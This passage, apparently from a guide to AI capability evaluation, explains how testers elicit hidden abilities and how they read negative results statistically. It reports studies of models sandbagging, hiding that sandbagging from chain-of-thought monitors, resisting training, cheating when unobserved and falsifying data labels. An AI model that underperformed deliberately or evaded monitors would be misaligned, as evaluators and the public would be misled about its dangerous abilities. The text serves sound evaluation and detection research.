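One way to test whether training reveals an ability or teaches it is to remove the information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave rewards at random, so if performance rises, the model can't have learned from the rewards which answers were right. The training prompts can still contribute to the improvement. In one experiment, they replaced the mathematical questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. One run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while without the instruction no run rose above 23%.

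They applied this method to versions of OLMo-2, an open model, saved at different points in its original training. On arithmetic problems, an early version hardly improved with either random or correct rewards. A much later version started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 percentage points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A version saved soon afterwards, when the original training had moved on to more carefully chosen material, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards alone.

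That last gain came mostly from four of eight runs, and some later versions got worse with random rewards. A large gain is good evidence that the model could already do much of the task, but the method is so erratic that a small gain is only weak evidence that it couldn't. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may only be learning to produce its answers more reliably.

The experiments with correct rewards have a clearer lesson for safety tests. Two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% before training, yet their best runs after the same training reached 8.5% and 55%. An evaluator who had only prompted them would have seen no difference. Mao and colleagues define what a model could attain within a training budget $B$ as

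$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\right],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{A}$ ranges over the permitted training methods and $J$ measures performance on the task. Like $R(t)$, this takes the best case over a set of conditions, but the conditions are training methods instead of prompts and tools. Trying a few methods again gives only a lower bound.

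### When an attacker could do the same training

For an open-weight model, it matters little to an inability claim whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, because $S$ already includes any fine-tuning an attacker could do. If training on a hundred examples with a modest amount of computing produces a dangerous ability, the attacker ends up with that ability either way.

The distinction matters more if users can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers. Training might then produce an ability that no user could reach, and the developer might add safeguards that the model doesn't need, though that mistake is safer than missing a real ability. If a service lets customers fine-tune a closed model, $S$ includes whatever training the service allows. If attackers might steal the weights, $S$ includes whatever they could do with them.

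The right amount of further training, like the choice of prompts and tools, depends on which attackers the claim covers. OpenAI further trained gpt-oss with its best internal methods, which suits a claim about well-funded groups but probably overstates what a novice could do.

### Why training should remove underperformance

If a model still fails after training on a dangerous task, its developer may argue that the failure reflects a real lack of ability. The argument has three premises:

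1. A model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. When the signal penalises underperformance, training removes it.

If they all hold, the score after training should be close to the model's best. The developer does not need to know why the model was underperforming, which is an advantage over searching for the right prompt.

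The training tasks may not resemble the test tasks closely enough for the first premise to hold. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly assign five to training and five to testing. If something suppresses the model's performance on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set, where training won't correct the problem. Evaluators also make the two sets differ on purpose, so that training doesn't teach the model the test answers. The more the sets differ, the less sure evaluators can be that training removed every cause of failure on the test.

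The experiments with passwords offer some reassurance, because training in one subject often unlocked others. But training in a subject that was never locked did not work well. Evaluators should therefore include tasks on which the model is likely to be underperforming, not just harmless ones from the same field.

Human demonstrations can undermine the second premise. If a model could do better than the people who wrote them, imitating those people may hold it back, much as Llama-7B's answers held back the password-locked models. People can partly compensate by spending a week on a demonstration of something the model does in minutes. That won't help if the model's best method is one people wouldn't think of, such as testing hundreds of small variations. Reinforcement learning allows such methods, but only if the scoring distinguishes excellent answers from good ones.

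Even a good training signal may not change the model enough. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. In reinforcement learning, the model may never succeed, which leaves nothing to reward. If a model underperforms on only one training task in 200, correcting this barely improves its average score, so training may not correct it. Some abilities also take too long to train directly. For example, a model might be able to learn from a month of experience on a job because its training on shorter jobs generalised, but evaluators could hardly run thousands of month-long attempts to train that ability. A model might also resist training on purpose, as Jang and colleagues trained some models to do.

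Developers can test the third premise by running the same training on a password-locked copy of their model. If this recovers the hidden ability, that supports using the training on the original model. But they can only lock away an ability they have already seen, so the test can't show whether training would bring out an ability that nobody has yet elicited.

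## What if a system performs below its ability on purpose?

Better prompts, larger budgets and repaired tools reveal an ability only if the system uses them. A system is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. "Deliberately" here means that the system could have done better, and that the best explanation for its low score is the test itself or the consequences a high score would have. Like "trying", the word doesn't imply an inner wish.

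Suppose the museum's managers write in their planning notes that they will withdraw any AI system able to change ticket prices, and the system can read these notes. It then fails every test involving prices but repairs dates and seat numbers as well as before. If it passes the price tests after someone deletes the note, it was probably sandbagging.

### Other reasons for a low score

Refusals are easier to deal with because evaluators can see and count them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 90% when every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer was counted as a success. Experts scored 80%, so whether the model outscored them depended on how those answers were counted.

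A careless system makes mistakes on all kinds of tasks, whatever the consequences of a high score, and a reminder or a second attempt often fixes them. A language model may also produce average work because it learned from text by people of average skill. For example, if the code around a bug looks like a beginner's, the model may continue in the same style. Asking for expert work, or training the model on examples of it, can correct this.

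Sandbagging can also start with the developer, who has an incentive to understate what a model can do if a high score would bring restrictions (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*). A developer could also cause hidden underperformance by accident. For example, if training removes only open refusals, a model might accept a harmful task and do it badly (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

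### Why sandbagging is worse than ordinary error

Suppose two systems can each do 80% of 200 test tasks, 20 of which are dangerous. The first is careless and fails a tenth of the tasks it can do, at the same rate on every kind. The second fails all the dangerous tasks and does its best on the rest.

| | All 200 tasks | The 20 dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True ability | 80% | 80% |
| Careless system | 72% | 72% |
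| Sandbagging system | 72% | 0% |

The total scores are identical, but the second system appears to lack exactly the abilities that an inability claim is about. A safety margin of ten points would cover the first system's error but not the second's. Repeating the test also helps only with the first system, which will rarely fail a task three times in a row if it fails by chance one time in ten. The second system would fail every time. Its good results elsewhere would also wrongly suggest that the tools and prompts were working.

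### From instructed models to an auditing game

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that prompting or fine-tuning could make language models do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while their general performance held up. In one version, the model had standing instructions to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information.

Later that year, Meinke and colleagues gave models a reason to underperform without telling them to. One model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, the model did worse than it did without this condition and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to.

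These experiments show that models can sandbag. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether evaluators would notice. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, and a "blue team" of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. Two of the models were password-locked, so the red team could prove that they had the hidden ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the five models odd behaviors to mislead the blue team.

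The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking puzzles, expert science questions and noughts and crosses. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read test records, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for each honest model.

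| Model | What it did | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one sandbagger, Oak, but raised false alarms on all three honest models and recommended the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit for release. In the second phase, it caught Cedar but missed Oak, and raised false alarms on two of the three honest models. It therefore judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would have averaged two and a half. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, which probably made the team sound surer than it was.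 Five models and one blue team are too few to give reliable error rates.

The false alarms came partly from expecting too much of the models. Yew was a copy, with extra layers that did nothing, of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference. The team thought Yew was larger, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. An AI agent that read the test records flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to 50%. Prompts were no more helpful, since even irrelevant ones sometimes raised the scores of honest models.

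In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading test records and raised no false alarms. Records can therefore expose clumsy sandbagging, but finding nothing in them is only weak evidence that a model hasn't been carefully trained to hide its ability.

### Restoring performance with training or noise

Training on one correct solution from the test itself was the most effective method in the game. It restored Cedar's performance on every test where Cedar was sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

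Honest models also improved with training. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team still suspected it. The size of a gain also did not show how much a model had been hiding, since Oak's password had raised its score by only 13 points. Training can therefore remove sandbagging without showing whether there was any.

The results depended heavily on which examples the models were trained on. Training Cedar on one test usually helped it on the others, but Oak improved on the hacking puzzles only after training on a hacking puzzle. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests did not restore performance at all.

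Reinforcement learning may be less dependable than supervised fine-tuning for recovering a hidden ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang and colleagues found that models they had trained to resist reinforcement learning could keep an ability hidden throughout that training. Supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the ability, and both monitors and random noise could expose the models.

The noise method comes from Tice and colleagues, who added small random numbers to a model's weights and ran the test again. Noise normally makes a model worse. But if it disrupts whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the ability itself, the score goes up. They measured this with an improvement ratio,

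$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ the best score at any noise level. They tried about 100 levels with five sets of random numbers each. Choosing the best of some 500 noisy copies would push the ratio slightly above 1 by luck alone, even for an honest model.

Across 23 combinations of model and test, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 when models performed honestly and between 1.18 and 10.3 when they sandbagged. The largest ratios partly reflect low starting scores, since a rise from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10. In another experiment, a system prompt encouraged Mistral Large to do its best on mathematics problems, but the model came across a developer's note that a high score would prevent its release. It underperformed without being told to, and noise raised its score by about half.

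The method worked much less well on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well. Models that followed an instruction to underperform had typically reached about 2. The noise method seems to work best on the least persistent kind of sandbagging, and it takes hundreds of runs, which requires a lot of compute when tasks last hours.

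### Odd patterns in the scores

Evaluators can also compare a model with its predecessors. If scores on dangerous tasks have risen with general ability over several generations, evaluators can predict the next model's score from its general ability. A model that improves at everything except dangerous tasks then deserves a closer look.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, did slightly worse than their predecessors on some biology tests but made a little progress on harder ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that this made him worry about sandbagging, more because of a general concern than because of these scores. A dip that small could easily come from chance or from more refusals. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would also push scores below the trend from earlier models, as the developer intends. And if several generations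 had all been sandbagging, the trend itself would be too low to reveal it.

A second kind of pattern appears within one test. A model of limited ability should answer most easy questions and few hard ones, so failing both equally often is strange. Scores below chance are even stranger. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 25 correct answers and has less than a one in a thousand chance of giving ten or fewer. A model that scores that low must somehow be using the right answers to avoid them.

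Few sandbagging models need to score that badly. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%, which looks like the score of a slightly weaker model. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes another sign of sandbagging. When the small model Llama-3-8B was told to sandbag, it favoured certain positions in the list of options, regardless of which answers were there. A more sophisticated model could avoid this pattern, according to the paper.

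Neither patterns of performance across difficulty levels nor internal signals are yet a dependable way to detect sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that a check across easy, medium and hard questions missed their sandbagging model. Classifiers reading internal signals wrongly flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models.

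### Looking inside the model

Such a classifier is called a probe. It checks activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, for a pattern linked to some behaviour. The blue team trained probes on models it had told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes' scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, which arguably made probes the best method of the first phase. But Baobab's double negatives also raised their scores, and the probes gave no useful signal on Oak. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results, so it missed Cedar.

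In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's attention heads work together. Attention heads are components that carry information between different parts of a text. They gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked the pairs of heads whose activity varied together most closely, and sorted the heads into groups with many links inside them.

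When models sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own group. In one model, the average head went from 7.0% of all possible links to 5.9%. This share fell by at least 0.31 percentage points in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming groups. Rewording the honest instruction changed it by at most 0.24 points, so the smallest drop from sandbagging was not much larger than the largest change from rewording.

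Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the missing performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered performance by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. But to find these heads, they had to compare honest and sandbagging runs of the same model, and evaluators who suspect real sandbagging don't know which runs are honest. Evaluators could ask the model to sandbag on harmless questions and look for the same heads, but a model that sandbags without being asked may not use those heads.

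### When a model recognises a test

A system can sandbag only on tests it can tell apart from other work. Signs that a model recognises it is being tested are called evaluation awareness. The model may write that it is being tested in its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before answering), or evaluators may infer this recognition from its activations.

Recent models show more of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives results from both OpenAI and Apollo Research.

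| Model and setting | Runs with signs of awareness | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits of behaviour | 43% | 36% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The rows measure different things, so the figures are mainly useful for comparisons within a row. OpenAI and Apollo counted expressions of awareness in written reasoning, and Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra rose to 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort. Anthropic counted runs in which internal signals of awareness seemed to affect a real choice. According to OpenAI's next system card, which Mowshowitz summarises, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

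Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score if it leads the model to withhold an ability, or to stop early because it concludes that the task is fake. A model that works equally hard in and out of tests will get the same score whether or not it recognises the test. In one OpenAI exercise, GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

Awareness of being tested can also change how a model gets its score. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If evaluators counted cheating as success, the line could lower Fable 5.2's score without changing its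 ability. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of propensity much more than tests of capability, because propensity tests aim to find out what a model does when it isn't being watched. Apollo judged that, because GPT-6 Astra showed so much of this awareness and testing lasted only three days, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how common awareness is but giving almost no estimate of its effect. For a capability test, evaluators can estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. Equal scores are reassuring unless the model takes both versions for tests.

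### Do current models sandbag without being asked?

Most of the evidence comes from models that were instructed, trained or given a reason to underperform. It shows that models can sandbag, but gives little indication of how often they do so in ordinary testing. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated AI company, it found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research unprompted. The model also did not start hiding its sandbagging from a monitor just because OpenAI told it the monitor was there. On this evidence, one could reasonably treat sandbagging as an unlikely explanation for a low score today.

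*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research, which seems at odds with AISI's result. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. Falsifying labels differs from deliberately failing a capability test, but in both cases a model delivers worse work than it could and presents it as genuine.

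Those who take the risk more seriously argue that evaluators would probably miss sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that a record of a model's actions is enough to catch it deleting a file, whereas sandbagging is a shortfall from an ability that nobody may have measured. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag and to avoid detection, then had a monitor read its chain of thought. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

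How much a clean result is worth depends on the chance $d$ that the check would catch a sandbagger. If $p$ is the probability of sandbagging before the check, and the check never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If the probability $p$ that a model is sandbagging is 10% before testing, passing a check that catches 95% of sandbagging models reduces it to about 0.6%. Passing a check that catches only 10% of them leaves it at about 9%.

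Few cases of sandbagging are known, but this suggests it is uncommon only to the extent that evaluators would have noticed it, which is doubtful for the newest models. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models on the test tasks whether or not anyone suspects them of sandbagging, since this training removed sandbagging that the blue team could not reliably detect. However, the sandbagging models in their study, like other password-locked models, may have been unusually easy to correct. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model, and that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

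## How strongly does a failed test count against a capability?

A clear scan doesn't prove that a patient is healthy, because every kind of scan misses some tumours. A medical test's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches. Similarly, a capability test's sensitivity is the share of systems with an ability that would show it on the test. Sandbagging, bad prompts, small budgets and missing tools all lower it.

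### What a miss rate does to a negative result

Suppose evaluators test 200 systems, half of which can do some dangerous task, and the test detects the ability 60% of the time. Of the 100 systems that can do the task, 60 pass and 40 fail. The other 100 all fail. So 40 of the 140 failures (29%) come from systems that can do the task. If the test detected the ability 95% of the time, only 5 of the 105 failures (about 5%) would.

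An evaluator with a single system can read these shares as probabilities. As with checks for sandbagging, the answer also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test:

| Probability before the test | After failing a 60% sensitive test | After failing a 95% sensitive test | After failing a 99% sensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 78% | 31% | 8% |

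If a developer's previous model almost managed the task, the bottom row probably applies to its successor. In that case, even if the successor fails a very good test, there is still a substantial chance that it has the ability.

Better elicitation raises a test's sensitivity. Perhaps 15 of the 40 missed systems refused, 12 ran out of tokens, 8 lacked a tool and 5 failed for unknown reasons. Fixing the first three problems would raise sensitivity from 60% to 95%. Repeating the original test would help much less. Three rounds would catch 94% of capable systems if each miss were random, but a system that refuses once will probably refuse again.

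The table assumes that systems without the ability never pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a failure is weaker evidence against the ability when such systems often pass. Suppose a system is equally likely to have the ability or lack it before testing. If 90% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones would pass, a failure lowers the chance that it has the ability to 10%. If 85% of incapable systems would pass instead, perhaps because they had memorised the answers, a failure lowers the chance only to 40%.

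To measure a test's sensitivity, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Password-locked models can serve this purpose. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Even a reported figure would overstate the test's sensitivity if the model under test hides its ability better than the reference model does. Sensitivity can also vary with the level of ability, so *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) defines it separately for each level of danger.

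### The rule of three

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any trial that found no side effects: how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The first question is about sensitivity, and the second has a simple numerical answer.

If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that it fails $n$ independent runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

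$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which drug-safety specialists use for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no successes.

Wang and colleagues took 128 failures in a row as a sign of inability, but the upper limit on the success rate after that many failures is 2.3%. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 90% of the time. To bring the limit below 0.1%, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without a success. With a budget of 50 million tokens per run, that could take 150 billion tokens for one task.

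Kaur calculated how often a test would find nothing even though the event does occur at a given rate:

| True rate per run | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | Almost never |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Sets of this size can rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred prompts, but not one that happens once in ten thousand.

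The same arithmetic limits what positive controls can prove. A test that catches five locked models out of five could still have a sensitivity of only 55%. Evaluators would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that the test's sensitivity is at least 95%.

### When one success is enough

The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is known as pass@k. The chance that all $k$ tries succeed is written pass^k. For independent tries,

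$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

A system with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, but only about a 0.01% chance of succeeding in all three of three tries.

One success is enough for harm when the attacker can easily retry after a failure and can recognise a success, as when attacking a private copy of a program. Reliability matters more when many steps must all go right. METR designed its tasks to resemble the routine work an AI system would have to do to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A system that completes each such task 10% of the time is extremely unlikely to complete dozens in a row, so METR averages the success rate over runs.

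METR also points out that scores based on whether a system succeeds at least once vary a lot when evaluators repeat a test, which makes it easier to rerun the test until it gives the result they want. For a task such as building a biological weapon, where one success could be enough, METR tentatively suggests giving the system ten times the budget and letting it decide how to divide that budget between separate attempts and one long one.

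A long chain of steps is much less of an obstacle if the system can check each step and try again. If each try has a 10% chance of success, allowing 30 tries per step raises the chance of completing a step to 96%, and the chance of completing 24 steps from practically zero to about 35%. Evaluators therefore need to know whether a mistake ends the attempt or only delays it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeated tries affect refusals. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of that increase could come from errors by the automatic judge. If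 every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. But a model that refuses a request once may well comply on a later try, so it would be a mistake to treat a single refusal as inability.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Even on simple tasks, a model's best performance can differ a lot from its most consistent performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model answered each question six times without tools.

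The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they tried each question in a family of four questions four times, they were practically certain to get at least one of the 16 answers right, whatever the family. But they averaged only 85.8% when all 16 had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure.

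In one family of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three. An evaluator who had used only the difficult variant would probably have concluded that most of these models lacked the skill.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. The results still show that failure on one question, even a simple one, is weak evidence about the skill it tests. But for a harmful task that needs 16 correct steps, the stricter score would be more relevant.

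### Runs that fail together

GPT-6.2 Astra's results also show why repeated runs can be less informative than they look. It scored 97.8% on a single try. If each answer had been an independent draw with that chance of success, it would have got about 91% of questions right on all four tries, and almost every question right at least once. The actual figures were 97.5% and 97.9%. Nearly all its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong every time, so repeating the test added very little information.

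The rule of three assumes independent runs. A common correction for runs that come in groups is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per group and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Take 3,000 failed runs, made up of 120 prompts with 25 runs each. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they are worth about 880 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.34%. If $\rho$ is 0.9, they are worth about 133, and the limit is 2.3%, hardly better than 128 independent runs. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for formal limits.

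Rewording a task gives more independent evidence than repeating it. Within families in *Humanity's First Exam*, $\rho$ was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. Human testers can also overcount their trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in response to the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first expert learned.

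### Inputs the testers did not use

More runs can't make up for testing the wrong inputs. If someone sends "sort out the date problem" to the museum's system 3,000 times and gets only advice, the rule of three puts a tight limit on the success rate of that prompt, but not on the success rate when an engineer asks the system to reproduce the fault first. The result therefore doesn't limit $R(t)$, the best success rate over the whole configuration set, because it covers only the configurations that the evaluators sampled.

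Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt in ordinary ways, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries, so the tests don't represent ordinary use. They might still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

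### From a small test to a large deployment

The rule of three uses only the fact that every run failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring how close each prompt came to succeeding. This measure is the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour. The highest probabilities matter most, because a large deployment will include prompts more effective than any in the test.

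They convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, using the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with each further factor of ten, so the forecast is 4.6% for the best prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the best in 100,000.

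To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

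A factor of ten either way is a wide range, but it is narrow enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred one. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

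The method can fail when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, so the line would describe only the other prompts. A deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred of them. In the paper's tests on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of a response starting with an offensive word for all eleven models.

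More realistic prompts help predict common behaviours. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Their forecasts of how often it would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, although one was 21 times too low. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

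Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers by altering its activations so that it gives them more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to give counts as a hundredth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's internals and still measures behavior only on the prompts that evaluators supply.

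### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between measured capability and the level judged dangerous. METR's protocol adjusts the measured score for further elicitation and other expected improvements before comparing it with the danger level. If the score is a time horizon $H$, the length of task a system can handle, the test is whether

$$H_{\text{measured}} \times g < H_{\text{danger}},$$

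where $g$ is the factor by which the horizon might still grow.

Evaluators can estimate $g$ from experience with earlier models. Suppose they measure a horizon of 2 hours and put the danger level at 16 hours. With five earlier models, another month of elicitation multiplied the horizon by 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3. The middle value gives an adjusted horizon of 3 hours, and the largest gives 6 hours. The largest is the safer choice, though if the new model is like the others, there is still a one in six chance that its gain will exceed all five.

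These gains have to cover whatever the test left out. AISI's larger token budget raised the estimated horizon of frontier models sevenfold, so if the evaluators used a small budget, the true horizon behind their 2-hour estimate might already be 14 hours. Similar starting scores can also be followed by very different gains, as in the training experiments by Mao and colleagues. In its guide to its early evaluation tools, METR describes its own estimates of this kind as very approximate. It thought its choice of tasks might have exaggerated the gains, but also that better elicitation was probably possible.

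### Why a negative result expires

If a developer's own team can't get much better performance from a model in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that other people are unlikely to make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make such gains easy.

Evaluators can use the remaining margin to estimate roughly how long the result will hold. In the example, the adjusted horizon of 6 hours could grow by a factor of 2.7 before it reached 16 hours. If new tools and methods doubled a fixed model's horizon every year, the result would hold for about 17 months. If they doubled it every six months, the result would hold for less than nine. Evaluators should test again well before then, because both the rate of progress and the danger level are uncertain.

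A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retest it, and can add safeguards or withdraw it if the margin disappears. A developer can't take back published weights, so the margin at release has to cover every later improvement in tools and fine-tuning.

Changes in how people use a model can also make a result out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this. A forecast based on last year's conversations could therefore be wrong even if nobody has found a better way to use the model.

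## When do test results support a claim that a system cannot cause a harm?

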